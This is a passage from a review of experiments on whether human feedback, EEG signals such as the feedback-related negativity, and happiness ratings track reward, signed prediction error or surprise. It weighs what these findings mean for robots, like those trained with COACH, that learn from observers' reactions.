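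Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that tiredness could explain this just as well as diminishing returns. The dog experiment avoids the problem by comparing different people at the same point in a session. Recordings of faces would have the same problem, because an observer who stops smiling at a successful robot may have come to expect success or may be bored.

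### How feedback replaces the critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates V and computes δ after each step. A positive δ makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative one makes it less likely. Since δ equals the advantage on average, and people's feedback seems to resemble the advantage, MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and put the feedback in its place. They call the method Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). After each action it changes the policy by

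Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, f is the person's feedback, α sets the size of the change, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others. The practical version also keeps a fading record of recent actions, so that a late reaction can still change the decision that caused it.

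Whether an observer's wrong expectation does damage depends partly on how the program uses the reaction. COACH is still guaranteed to improve the policy when the average feedback differs from the advantage, as long as it equals Q minus an amount that is the same for every action. The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so pushing all of them up equally has no effect. The pessimistic observer, with average errors of +0.8 and +0.2, would therefore teach the robot to prefer the firm grasp just as an accurate observer would, although the individual updates would be noisier. A program that treated those errors as advantages would wrongly conclude that the clumsy grasp was better than usual.

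MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A trainer used a game controller to teach it five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the trial doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

In the same trial, treating comparative feedback as reward led a robot to abandon a behavior its trainer had just rewarded. The robot used TAMER, an older method that treats each piece of feedback as an example of how much reward an action deserves. The researchers gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot stayed still, as intended. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it began to move. One reward was less than the earlier burst of rewards, so the program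 lowered its estimate of what staying still was worth. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft from raw images in 10 to 15 minutes. Trainers could only give −1, 0 or 1, so their feedback could indicate better or worse, but not by how much.

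Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH with feedback given as reward, as advantage, or as a label of 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one. They found that the original method can settle on a poor policy, partly because it ignores the discount on later rewards. They proved that a modified version converges with all three types of feedback, so it may matter less to a learner of this type whether people report reward or advantage. But the proofs assume that the feedback exactly follows the formula for one of the three types, and none of these formulas describes surprise.

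People in these experiments gave feedback deliberately, moving a slider or pressing buttons to teach, and the researchers did not analyse their faces, so applying the results to involuntary reactions is an inference. A trainer may withhold praise because the dog no longer needs it, but an observer who is not teaching has no such reason to stop smiling. Judging by the museum study by Li and colleagues, deliberate feedback and facial expressions also seem to overlap only modestly.

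### The dopamine theory of the FRN

Brain responses provide more direct evidence, since people don't choose them to teach. Holroyd and Coles connected the FRN to midbrain neurons that release dopamine and appear to compute reward prediction errors. *Modulation of feedback-related negativity during trial-and-error exploration and encoding of behavioral shifts* (Sallet, Camille and Procyk, 2013) summarises the proposed mechanism. The proposal is that when a result is worse than expected, the dopamine signal lifts the inhibition of neurons in the cingulate cortex, near the midline of the brain, and their activity produces the negative deflection on the scalp.

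If the theory is right, the FRN should be able to occur before the final result. Stewardson and Sambrook (2021) note in *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli* that temporal-difference learning produces an error as soon as expectations change.

Researchers often measure the FRN as the difference in voltage between bad and good results. The theory also predicts that this difference should be larger for unlikely results than for likely ones, because it holds that the FRN tracks signed error. If the FRN tracks reward, the difference should be the same for both, and if it tracks surprise, there should be no difference.

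At first, the evidence for Holroyd and Coles's theory came from a single experiment. Later studies were hard to combine because they measured the FRN in different ways, sometimes in time windows that did not overlap. In *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs*, Sambrook and Goslin (2015) traced the published voltage graphs so that they could measure them all in the same window, roughly 230 to 340 milliseconds after feedback. They used 55 datasets, eight of them unpublished.

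The difference between bad and good results was −3.10 microvolts when the results were unlikely and −1.56 when they were likely. It was also larger for high stakes (−2.20) than for low ones (−1.52). The theory predicts both effects, but only the effect of probability shows that expectation matters, so it is the stronger evidence against the reward view. Experiments on stakes usually keep the expected value constant, often at zero, so the signed error and the reward rise together.

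Sambrook and Goslin also found strong responses to the size and improbability of results, whether the results were good or bad. Some researchers, including Huang and Yu (2014) in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, have argued that the FRN itself does not reflect whether a result is better or worse than expected.

The meta-analysis's most important finding for research on observers is that the interaction between good or bad outcomes and the size of the error shrank as people had less control over the result. It was −2.47 microvolts when their actions determined the result, −0.88 when they acted but could only guess, and −0.07 when they had no meaningful action to take. The last estimate is uncertain because it comes from only five datasets. Even the people in that group were receiving feedback about money, and Sambrook and Goslin excluded all experiments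 in which people watched somebody else perform. Their results therefore support a signed error in people who act, but do not show that observers have the same response.

### Asking people what they expect

Most of these experiments inferred people's expectations from the odds, but in *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021) asked participants directly what they expected. Forty people tried to press a button at the right moment after a tone. Before learning how well they had done, they marked on a scale how early or late they thought they had been, and how confident they were. They then saw the true result on the same kind of scale.

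This allowed the researchers to separate three quantities that usually go together. The size of the miss corresponds to reward, since a smaller miss is a better result. The reward prediction error is positive if the miss was smaller than the person predicted and negative if it was larger. The sensory prediction error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions on the scale, regardless of which was better. For example, an archer who expects to miss 20 centimetres to the left but misses 20 centimetres to the right did as well as predicted, so the reward prediction error is zero and the sensory prediction error is 40 centimetres.

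The FRN was larger when the result was worse than predicted (p < 0.001). Once the statistical model included this prediction error, neither the size of the miss nor the sensory error had a significant effect. A large miss that people expected therefore did not produce a large FRN just because of its size. A later wave, the P3a, increased with the sensory error and with people's confidence, which is closer to surprise. Recordings from the same person can contain both kinds of signal within a fraction of a second, and a decoder trained on the whole recording could use either.

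The experiment also bears on whether reactions concern actions or results. People made their predictions after pressing the button, when they already had some idea of how well they had timed it. The FRN reflected the prediction error that remained after they had taken this into account. This fits the earlier point that a decoder using only reactions after the result could miss the observer's judgment of the action.

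An observer usually knows less about an action than the person performing it. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people predict their own results partly from an internal copy of the command they send to their muscles. Someone watching a robot has no such copy and relies on what they can see, so more of their prediction error may occur only when the result appears.

### Happiness after a gamble

Facial expressions may depend on how people feel, and feelings seem to depend on expectations. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness on a slider. Although they earned £28.51 on average, their happiness went from 60 out of 100 at the start to 54 at the end, a change that was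 not statistically significant.

The researchers modelled happiness as a baseline plus the effects of recent trials:

happiness = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub> · CR + w<sub>2</sub> · EV + w<sub>3</sub> · (R − EV).

CR is a guaranteed amount the person chose to take, EV is the average payoff of a gamble they chose, and R is what the gamble paid. The last term is the prediction error. The full model adds up each term over all trials so far and multiplies each trial's effect by γ for every trial since. Here γ is a forgetting factor, not the discount on future rewards. γ averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

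All three kinds of event raised happiness, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values. For a single gamble, the last two terms can be rearranged as w<sub>3</sub>R − (w<sub>3</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>)EV. If the two weights were equal, the expectation would cancel out and happiness would depend only on the payoff. If w<sub>2</sub> were zero, only the prediction error would matter. The estimates fell between these extremes, so a high expectation reduced the pleasure of a given payoff, but having something to look forward to still had some benefit. That benefit may itself be a kind of prediction error, since an attractive gamble improves a person's prospects as soon as it appears.

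A second experiment separated the effect of anticipation from that of the result by hiding the result of about half the gambles from 21 people. Good prospects raised happiness even when people never saw the result. When they saw it, happiness rose with the payoff and fell with the amount they had expected, as it should if people respond to the difference. However, the model with prediction errors fitted only slightly better than one with plain payoffs, explaining a median of 43% of the variation compared with 39%.

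The team then put a shorter version of the task in a smartphone game, where 18,420 unpaid players gambled for points. The same pattern appeared, even in the players' first happiness ratings, after only two or three choices. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) again found that prediction errors had more weight than expected values in laboratory, online and clinical datasets.

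The size of the payoff may matter less than the model implies. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a learning task in which the amount at stake was unrelated to the chance of winning. Happiness followed the difference between the result and the probability of winning, but not the reward prediction error, which also depends on the amount. If faces work the same way, they would show whether a result was better than expected but little about how much was at stake. This could be one reason the Robotaxi observers' reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 looked so similar.

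Slider ratings of happiness and facial expressions are different measures and may change at different speeds. But if an observer's face partly reflects mood, a decoder will have trouble linking an expression to a single event. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, the latest trial accounts for only about 39% of the total weight in a long series, so an observer might react weakly to a robot's mistake after a run of unexpected successes.

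### From taking part to watching

The people in these experiments were mostly responding to their own results, but there is some evidence that other people's results affect feelings too. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that happiness depended on a partner's rewards as well as a person's own, and that unequal results lowered it whether the person was ahead or behind. Fairness probably matters less with a robot, which doesn't keep its winnings, but responsibility may matter more. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), the model that best explained happiness included people's responsibility for what happened to their partner. Someone who trained a robot may therefore react differently to its failures than someone who is only watching.

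Sport is a closer comparison, since fans watch others perform and cannot control the result. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) cites correlational evidence that sporting results affect mood, and argues more generally that mood depends on the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes. This makes it plausible that people can respond to whether an outcome is better or worse than expected when they only watch, at least if they care who wins. The evidence doesn't show that the response will be visible in the face after each event, or that it will appear in the FRN.

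The error effect was nearly absent in passive tasks, which is a reason for caution about brain signals in particular. The Robotaxi observers may have been between passive and active, because choosing a vehicle before each episode could have given them a feeling of control. In Sambrook and Goslin's classification, that would be closer to guessing, where the effect was moderate, than to passive viewing. A worker watching a factory robot that somebody else chose would have less reason to feel in control.

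Observers also have less information about what to expect. Rutledge's gamblers could see the possible payoffs on the screen, and the people in Frömer's experiment had just performed the action themselves. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer has to estimate an agent's policy by watching what it does, and they suggest studying how people form these estimates and how the estimates differ from the actual policy.

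## The view that reactions report surprise, good or bad

A third possibility is that the brain responds whenever a prediction fails, whether the result is good or bad. Mistakes would then draw a special response only because people usually expect things to go right. Someone who expected failure would respond just as strongly to a success.

Sambrook and Goslin's meta-analysis partly supports this view, since it found strong responses to unlikely results, both good and bad. But it also found that responses differed between good and bad results that were equally unlikely, which surprise alone can't explain. The debate since then has largely been about what that difference means.

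### A model without good or bad

Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, turned the idea into a computer model. The medial prefrontal cortex is on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and includes the anterior cingulate cortex, the most commonly proposed source of the FRN. Other researchers had linked the region to errors, conflict between competing responses, and reward. Alexander and Brown proposed that it predicts the result of an action and becomes active when the predicted result does not occur.

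The predicted response-outcome (PRO) model first learns which results tend to follow an action in a given situation, treating good and bad results the same way. Most reinforcement learning models predict a single number, the total future reward. The PRO model instead keeps a separate prediction for each combination of response and result, such as pressing the left button and being correct, or pressing it and being wrong.

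Each prediction also includes a time. Its activity climbs towards the moment when the result is due. If the result occurs, it suppresses the activity. If nothing suppresses it, the activity peaks at around the expected time and then fades. The model adds up whatever activity is left over:

ω<sup>N</sup> = Σ<sub>i</sub> max(P<sub>i</sub> − O<sub>i</sub>, 0).

P<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the prediction for result i, which is roughly its probability, and O<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that result occurred and 0 if it didn't. Alexander and Brown write V for the prediction, but this is not value in the earlier sense. They call the total "negative surprise", where "negative" means that something expected is missing, which may be good news. Swapping P and O gives "positive surprise", the response to an unpredicted result.

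For example, a person might expect to be correct 90% of the time on a task. If they make an error, the correct result they predicted with probability 0.9 does not occur, so negative surprise is 0.9. If they are correct, only the error they predicted with probability 0.1 does not occur, so negative surprise is 0.1. The table shows how these values change with the error rate.

| Expected error rate | Negative surprise after an error | Negative surprise after a correct response |
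|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first row, which resembles most laboratory tasks, the model looks like an error detector, although nothing in it represents an error as bad. When Alexander and Brown simulated a task with a 70% error rate, correct responses produced the larger signal instead. They note that this agrees with earlier findings and is hard to reconcile with theories in which the region responds only to errors.

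The model accounts for many other results, including the finding that the FRN grows as errors become less expected. However, Alexander and Brown set its seven free parameters using ten measurements of people's speed and accuracy, and no brain data. They describe its predictions about brain activity as qualitative, so it can predict which of two conditions should produce the larger response, but not how many microvolts to expect.

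In the simulation, feedback that arrived 400 milliseconds late on a fifth of trials increased the surprise signal, even when its content was expected. A decoder that relied on this kind of signal could mistake a delay for a failure. Alexander and Brown had no experimental test of this timing prediction and called for one.

Another simulation modeled people who pay particular attention to rewards by giving good results more influence on learning than bad ones. The simulated response to errors was stronger because the model had learned a stronger prediction of success. Two people with the same success rate might therefore respond differently to the same failure.

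### An expected shock that doesn't come

Experiments that use only rewards can't easily separate this view from Holroyd and Coles's theory that the FRN reflects a signed error. If a person expects money and doesn't get it, the result is both worse than expected and the absence of something expected, and either could cause the FRN.

Omitting an expected punishment separates signed from unsigned prediction error. If a person expects a painful shock and it doesn't come, the signed error is positive because the result is better than expected. The unsigned error is still large because it measures only how far the result was from what the person expected.

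| Event | Signed error | Unsigned error | Is something expected missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money doesn't come | Negative | Large | Yes |
| Unexpected money comes | Positive | Large | No |
| Expected shock doesn't come | Positive | Large | Yes |
| Unexpected shock comes | Negative | Large | No |

Suppose a person unexpectedly receives money or a shock, or doesn't receive money or a shock they expected. A signal that follows signed error should respond similarly to missing money and an unexpected shock, because both are worse than expected. A signal that follows unsigned error should respond similarly to all four events if they are equally unlikely and matter equally to the person. A signal that responds to missing events should respond similarly to missing money and a missing shock.

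The PRO model can produce either of the last two patterns. If it predicts every possible result, including "no shock", negative surprise is 1 minus the probability of what happened, as in the error-rate table. But if the absence of a shock doesn't count as a result, a shock predicted with a probability of 0.75 produces a negative surprise of 0.75 when it doesn't come and 0 when it does. So the pattern depends on what the brain counts as a result, which is hard to know in advance.

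Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, ran this test with blocks of trials about money and blocks about shocks to the finger. Symbols told people what they were about to receive, which they could not control. The amount of money or pain and its probability also varied, giving 16 conditions. The researchers measured the FRN 230 to 270 milliseconds after the symbol that announced the result.

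In the money blocks, an unexpected lack of money produced a more negative voltage than unexpected money, as the signed theory predicts. In the pain blocks, an unexpected lack of pain also produced a more negative voltage than unexpected pain. The signed theory predicts the opposite, because avoiding a shock is good news.

Talmi and colleagues concluded that the FRN reflects a salience prediction error, a term that usually means an unsigned one. But their result doesn't match an unsigned error, which would be the same for unexpected pain and the unexpected absence of pain. The result best fits a response to expected events that don't happen.

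### The same test in a brain scanner

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, repeated the comparison with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity far more precisely than EEG but is too slow to isolate the FRN. They recruited 39 people and analysed data from 30. On each of 280 trials, a pie chart showed a 25% or 75% chance of receiving either 10 yuan or a shock to the hand. People pressed one of two buttons to predict whether they would receive the money or shock, and a second chart then showed the result.

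People's predictions didn't simply follow the odds. When the chart showed a 25% chance of a shock, they still predicted one on about 38% of trials. An analysis based only on the odds would have misclassified those trials. The buttons didn't record confidence, though, so hesitant and firm predictions counted the same.

Several brain areas responded the same way to errors about money and about pain, including the fusiform gyrus on both sides, the right middle frontal gyrus and part of the left cingulate gyrus. The researchers also looked for areas that responded in opposite ways to the two, as a signed error requires, and found none. They took this as support for a salience prediction error.

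Their calculation makes this less convincing. They gave an error of +1 when money or a shock came unexpectedly and −1 when it unexpectedly failed to come. An area that tracked unsigned error would be equally active in both cases and would not have passed their test. The areas that did pass were more active when something came than when nothing did. The fusiform gyrus, which processes visual images, may instead have been responding to differences in what people saw. A blue disc followed by a picture of a banknote or a lightning bolt signalled that something was coming, whereas a grey disc followed by a grey screen signalled that nothing was.

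The results also fit poorly with the PRO model. Gu and colleagues found no shared error signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, and parts of it were more active after expected results than after unexpected ones. However, these parts were towards the front and bottom of the region, and the model mainly concerns the upper part.

Other imaging evidence points to a signed response when expected pain doesn't come. In *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling*, midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons responded more to an omitted shock when the shock had been more likely or would have been more intense. Activity in reward regions also rose with how pleasant people found the relief. The effects of probability and intensity don't show whether the error is signed, since signed and unsigned error would both grow with them, but the link with pleasantness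 favours a signal that responds to better-than-expected outcomes.

### The reply from Holroyd's laboratory

*Reward positivity* (Heydari and Holroyd, 2016) challenged Talmi's result with a simpler task. Holroyd had helped to propose the signed theory, but Talmi was also involved in the experiment. Heydari describes it in detail in a 2015 thesis, *Feedback Related Negativity*, and thanks Talmi for supervising it in Manchester.

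Thirty people walked through a virtual T-shaped maze and chose the left or right arm on each trial. They were looking for 10 pence in one condition and trying to avoid a shock in the other. They learned what they had found from a picture of a fruit. Heydari gave two reasons for the changes. Sixteen conditions may have been too confusing for people to respond to good and bad news in the usual way, and earlier work had found that the signed response was weaker when people had no control.

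She measured the same difference between good and bad feedback, now called the reward positivity. Researchers renamed it after finding that much of the difference came from a positive deflection after good feedback. Between 240 and 340 milliseconds, the voltage was 6.3 microvolts lower after no money than after money. The difference between a shock and no shock was only 0.2 microvolts, which was not statistically significant.

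This result contradicts Talmi's, but it doesn't confirm the signed theory, which predicted a clearly higher voltage after news of no shock than after news of a shock. A difference in that direction appeared later, between 400 and 500 milliseconds, and was about 3.6 microvolts. Heydari suggests that this was a delayed reward positivity, but she found it in an exploratory analysis, and the P3 usually dominates the recording at that time.

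The probabilities also limit what the experiment can show. Unknown to the participants, each result came half the time whatever they chose. If they noticed, every result was equally surprising, at 1 bit, so surprise can't explain the 6.3-microvolt effect of money. The experiment can test what kind of news the brain responds to, but without likely and unlikely versions of each result, it can't show whether the response grows with the prediction error.

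Rawls and colleagues raise another objection, which also applies to Talmi's experiment. A shock comes immediately, but the money comes at the end of the session. If the brain processes immediate and delayed consequences differently, comparing shocks with money could be misleading.

### More or less than expected

Using money for both reward and punishment avoids that problem. Huang and Yu showed 15 people a pie chart of their chance of winning money, or of losing it, which was either 30% or 70%, and then showed them the result. Wins and losses ranged from 10 to 39 yuan, and gain and loss trials came in the same blocks. People pressed a key to confirm each result but couldn't influence it.

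The voltage was more negative after no win than after a win, and after no loss than after a loss. It averaged 0.32 microvolts when nothing was won or lost and 2.07 microvolts after a gain or loss. Huang and Yu concluded that the FRN shows whether people got more or less than they expected, not whether the result was better or worse. Avoiding a loss is good, but it is also less than expected because no money changed hands.

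The pattern across probabilities doesn't quite fit this reading. If the FRN followed a "more or less" error, rarity should make the voltage more negative when nothing came and less negative when something did. Instead, the voltage was more negative for rare results in general (0.57 microvolts, compared with 1.82 for common ones), with no significant sign that the effect depended on whether anything came. The data look more like the sum of two responses, one to missing events and one to rare events. With only 15 people, though, the study could easily have missed a more complicated pattern.

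People also rated how surprised they felt on a ten-point scale. Ratings averaged 5.85 for rare results and 3.52 for common ones, and did not differ significantly between gains, losses and results of nothing. At least in this task, surprise tracked the probability of a result and not its value.

### The FRN and frontal theta

The experiment by Rawls and colleagues adds trials with no points at stake and measures a second signal, frontal midline theta. This is a rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second over the middle of the front of the head. It increases after unexpected events at about the same time as the FRN, so some researchers had treated the two as one response. The team recorded both signals from the same electrode in 51 people.

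| Trial type | FRN | Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to gain points | More negative after failure | Stronger after failure |
| Chance to lose points | More negative after success | No clear difference |
| No points at stake | No difference | Stronger after failure |

The FRN reversed between gains and losses, as it did for Talmi's team and for Huang and Yu. It was 0.70 microvolts more negative when people missed a gain than when they got it, and 1.01 microvolts more negative when they avoided a loss than when they suffered it. These people had to press a button in time, so the reversal can't be only a product of passive tasks, which is what the reply from Holroyd's laboratory had suggested.

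The success rates don't support Rawls and colleagues' interpretation of the reversal as an unsigned prediction error. People succeeded on about 66% of trials. If they expected that rate, success had an unsigned error of 0.34 times the stake and failure had one of 0.66, whether they were trying to gain points or avoid losing them. Failure therefore had the larger error in both kinds of trial, yet the FRN was more negative after failure on gain trials and after success on loss trials. In both cases, the more negative FRN followed the outcome that left people's points unchanged.

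The effect of stakes is inconclusive. The FRN was less negative on 20-point trials than on 5-point or 10-point trials, for both gains and losses. If it reflected an error in the number of points, the FRN difference between getting points and getting none should have grown with the stakes, but the researchers report no such effect.

In the trials with no points, which are easier to interpret, failure was also rarer than success, but the FRN was practically the same after both (p = 0.94). Rarity alone was evidently not enough to affect it. Theta did increase after these failures, as a surprise signal should, and it didn't depend on the number of points.

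But theta isn't a clean measure of surprise either. On loss trials, it was about equally strong after success and failure. The researchers suggest that the threat of a loss had already raised it, leaving little room for a further increase. Failure was also always rarer and worse than success, so theta could have been responding to poor performance. They accept that a better test would make success and failure equally likely or vary their probabilities systematically.

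### Several signals in one recording

Some of the disagreement may arise because several responses overlap in time. Hoy and colleagues analysed EEG from single trials of a timing task to estimate the separate effects of whether a result was good or bad, the size of the prediction error, and the result's probability. They found an early effect of signed prediction error, then an effect of the error's size, and then an effect of probability over the front of the scalp.

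Analysing wins and losses separately showed that the signed effect was a mixture. Losses produced a negative theta-range wave at the front of the head, and wins produced a slower positive wave further back. Both waves grew with the size of the error, and neither is signed by itself. But if a loss with an error of 2 lowers the voltage by 2 units and a win with an error of 2 raises it by 2, a straight line fitted to all the trials will show a perfect signed error.

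If both waves are present, their combination may work as well for a decoder as a true signed signal. A decoder that used only one wave would be much worse at distinguishing better-than-expected results from worse-than-expected ones.

Other experiments have separated the responses in time. In *Mediofrontal event-related potentials in response to positive, negative and unsigned prediction errors*, the value of better-than-expected results affected the voltage between 275 and 310 milliseconds. *Temporal dissociation of salience and prediction error responses* used pleasant and unpleasant tastes, matched for how strongly people liked or disliked them, and found a typical FRN and, at a different time, a salience response. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) adds support for a signed signal. It reports that when better-than-expected news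 moves from the feedback to the cues that predict a reward, the reward positivity moves with it, as temporal-difference learning requires.

A decoder trained on a long stretch of EEG will rely most on whichever of these signals is easiest to detect in a single noisy trial. If failures were rare in the training data, you can't tell from high accuracy which signal that was. A narrower time window might help, but the responses overlap, and if Heydari is right about the delayed response, the same signal can shift by about 150 milliseconds between tasks.

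An unsigned error can't tell a program whether to raise or lower its estimate, only how much to learn. Diederen and Fletcher describe a rule in which the learning rate follows the size of recent errors:

new rate = γ × size of last error + (1 − γ) × old rate.

Here γ sets how quickly the rate changes. With γ at 0.5, an old rate of 0.2 and an error of size 0.8, the new rate is 0.5. The calculation is the same for good and bad surprises. Alexander and Brown's model instead learns more slowly after a large surprise, on the assumption that a rare event in a stable situation is probably noise. So even with a perfect surprise decoder, the designer would still have to decide whether the program should learn more or less from surprising events.

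### Outcomes for oneself and outcomes for others

Participants in these experiments all received the money, points or shocks themselves. The original PRO model predicts only the results of a person's own actions, so it doesn't directly apply to someone watching a robot. Alexander and Brown (2014), in *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction*, showed in simulations that the same model can learn to predict events that don't depend on the person's actions. This makes it reasonable to expect surprise responses in observers, but the simulations don't show that an event has the same effect when it happens to somebody else.

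The trials with no points may be the closest comparison to an observer with nothing to gain or lose. On those trials, theta differed between success and failure, but the FRN didn't. If observers resemble those participants, a decoder may find a response to the robot's unexpected failures that contains little information about how much the failures matter.

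## Do observers' brains respond to errors or to unexpected actions?

When people watch someone else make a mistake, their brains produce a response called the oERN, which is similar to the response to their own mistakes. Van Schie and colleagues reported it in 2004 in people watching a flanker task, in which a player responds to the middle item in a row and ignores its neighbours. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, describe the oERN as smaller and later than the response to one's own errors. It peaks between about 130 and 300 milliseconds, depending on the task, while the response to one's own errors peaks within 100 milliseconds. Both are strongest over the front and middle of the scalp and probably come from the anterior cingulate cortex.

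A signal like this would be very useful to a program that learns from its audience, if it marked errors specifically. But errors were also rare in the early experiments, so the oERN could be a response to surprise, as Alexander and Brown's model implies. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to test unexpected correct actions or expected errors.

### The shell game

Kobza and Bellebaum (2013) made some correct actions unexpected by having observers watch someone play a shell game. A ball goes under one of two shells, the shells change places a few times, and the player points a joystick at the shell he thinks is hiding the ball. The observers watched from above and could see the ball throughout. In some trials the ball switched shells while the shells were changing places, supposedly without the player seeing it. After a switch, observers should expect the player to point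 at the empty shell, so they should be surprised if he points at the ball, which he would do only by accident.

Wrong choices produced the larger negative deflection in ordinary trials, but correct choices did after a switch. The proportion of correct choices was the same in both conditions, so how often each type of choice occurred can't explain the reversal.

This looks like strong evidence for surprise, but observers who take the player's point of view might instead be responding to an error. A player who believes the ball is on the left but points to the right has made an error given his belief, even if the ball happens to be on the right.

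| Did the ball switch unseen? | Player points at | Actual result | For the observer | By the player's own lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ball | Right | Expected | Right |
| No | Empty shell | Wrong | Unexpected | Mistake |
| Yes | Ball | Right | Unexpected | Mistake |
| Yes | Empty shell | Wrong | Expected | Right |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the original experiment can't distinguish between them. The same laboratory later found that the larger response to unexpected choices appeared only in people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. This finding could fit either explanation, because empathic people may feel the player's own mistakes more, or they may be better at predicting what the player will do.

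Whether observers' brains respond to errors or to unexpected actions, the signal is awkward to use as a reward. Suppose an observer knows that a cup has moved and the robot doesn't. If the robot reaches for the old position, misjudges the distance and picks up the cup by accident, the observer's brain may respond as if to an error.

### Making the player guess

Albrecht and Bellebaum tried to separate responses to errors from responses to unexpected actions by making the game harder. In half of the trials, each rotation took 255 milliseconds instead of 850, and the researchers told observers that the player would often have to guess at this speed. This should weaken the observers' expectations without changing what counts as a mistake for the player. The effect should therefore shrink in the fast trials if the brain response depends on expectations, but not if it depends on the player's mistakes.

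The experiment tested 38 people, 33 of whom were included in the analysis. The player, "Daniel", was fictitious, and a program made half of his choices wrong in every condition. Two blocks of trials always contained the trick and two never did, and observers knew which kind of block was coming. On 48 further trials, the game stopped before Daniel chose, and observers had to predict where he would point.

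The answers show that the manipulation only partly worked. The trick reduced the share of trials on which observers expected a correct choice by about 35 percentage points at the slow speed and about 15 at the fast speed. Nearly all of this difference between speeds came from the trials without a trick. After a trick, speed did not significantly affect what observers expected (p = 0.299).

The EEG results are harder to interpret. Albrecht and Bellebaum had predicted an effect of expectation between 250 and 420 milliseconds after the choice, where the earlier shell-game experiments had found one, but they found none. Instead, wrong choices produced a larger response than right ones in the fast trials (p = 0.033), with or without the trick. This fits a response to plain errors, which neither reading of the original experiment predicts.

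After looking at the recordings, the researchers also analysed an earlier wave, which peaked at about 159 milliseconds. In the slow trials, this wave was larger after unexpected choices than after expected ones, but only in people with high empathy. In the fast trials, the pattern reversed. Without a trick, the wave was larger after correct choices, which observers mildly expected (p = 0.044), and after a trick, wrong choices showed a similar trend (p = 0.081). Weaker expectations in the fast trials don't explain this reversal, because they should only have made the effect smaller.

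Albrecht and Bellebaum suspect that observers compared the fast trials with the slow ones mixed in among them, and so unknowingly underestimated how likely the expected choice was. They cite an experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues in which good and bad feedback were equally rare and drew similar FRNs, although more than half of the participants said afterwards that bad feedback had been more frequent. So the expectations people report may differ from the ones their brains use. But a theory of hidden expectations can explain almost any result, including this reversal.

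The most direct test related each observer's answers to the size of their early response. The more an observer expected a choice, the smaller the response (p = 0.034). The effect explained only about 2% of the variation, and the researchers excluded one more participant as an outlier before calculating it. Adding empathy to the model didn't improve it, which suggests empathy matters mainly because it helps people form expectations. Albrecht and Bellebaum warn that their results could be a false positive.

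The design also has a logical problem. If Daniel has lost track of the shells, he has no belief about where the ball is, so pointing at either shell is hardly a mistake from his point of view. Fast trials may therefore make a wrong choice less of a mistake to the player, as well as weakening the observer's expectations. If so, an effect of speed wouldn't show whether observers' brains respond to errors or to unexpected actions.

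A second experiment strengthened the case for expectation. *Disentangling effects of expectancy, accuracy, and empathy* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2021) again used situations in which observers knew something the player didn't. According to the summary in Albrecht's doctoral thesis, *Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions* (2022), expectations estimated for single trials predicted the size of a later wave than the one in the first experiment. Empathy again influenced expectations but explained nothing beyond them. Single-trial estimates are a better measure than an average over 12 questions in each condition.

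The effect appeared late in the original shell game, early in the version with blocks, and late again in the follow-up. Albrecht and Bellebaum attribute the early effect to the blocks, because observers who knew a trick was coming could prepare their prediction. If they are right, a decoder trained on a fixed time window could lose the signal because observers had become used to the task.

### An avatar that usually misses

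The other approach is to make errors common. The experiment most often cited against the surprise view is Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018), *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*. Twenty-five people wore 3D glasses in a room with a virtual scene projected on its walls. They saw a virtual body from a first-person perspective, so its right arm appeared to extend from their own shoulder. The arm reached for a glass on a table, missing it in 70 of 100 trials and grasping it in the rest. The two movements were identical for the first 700 milliseconds, and then the unsuccessful one veered off over the last 300.

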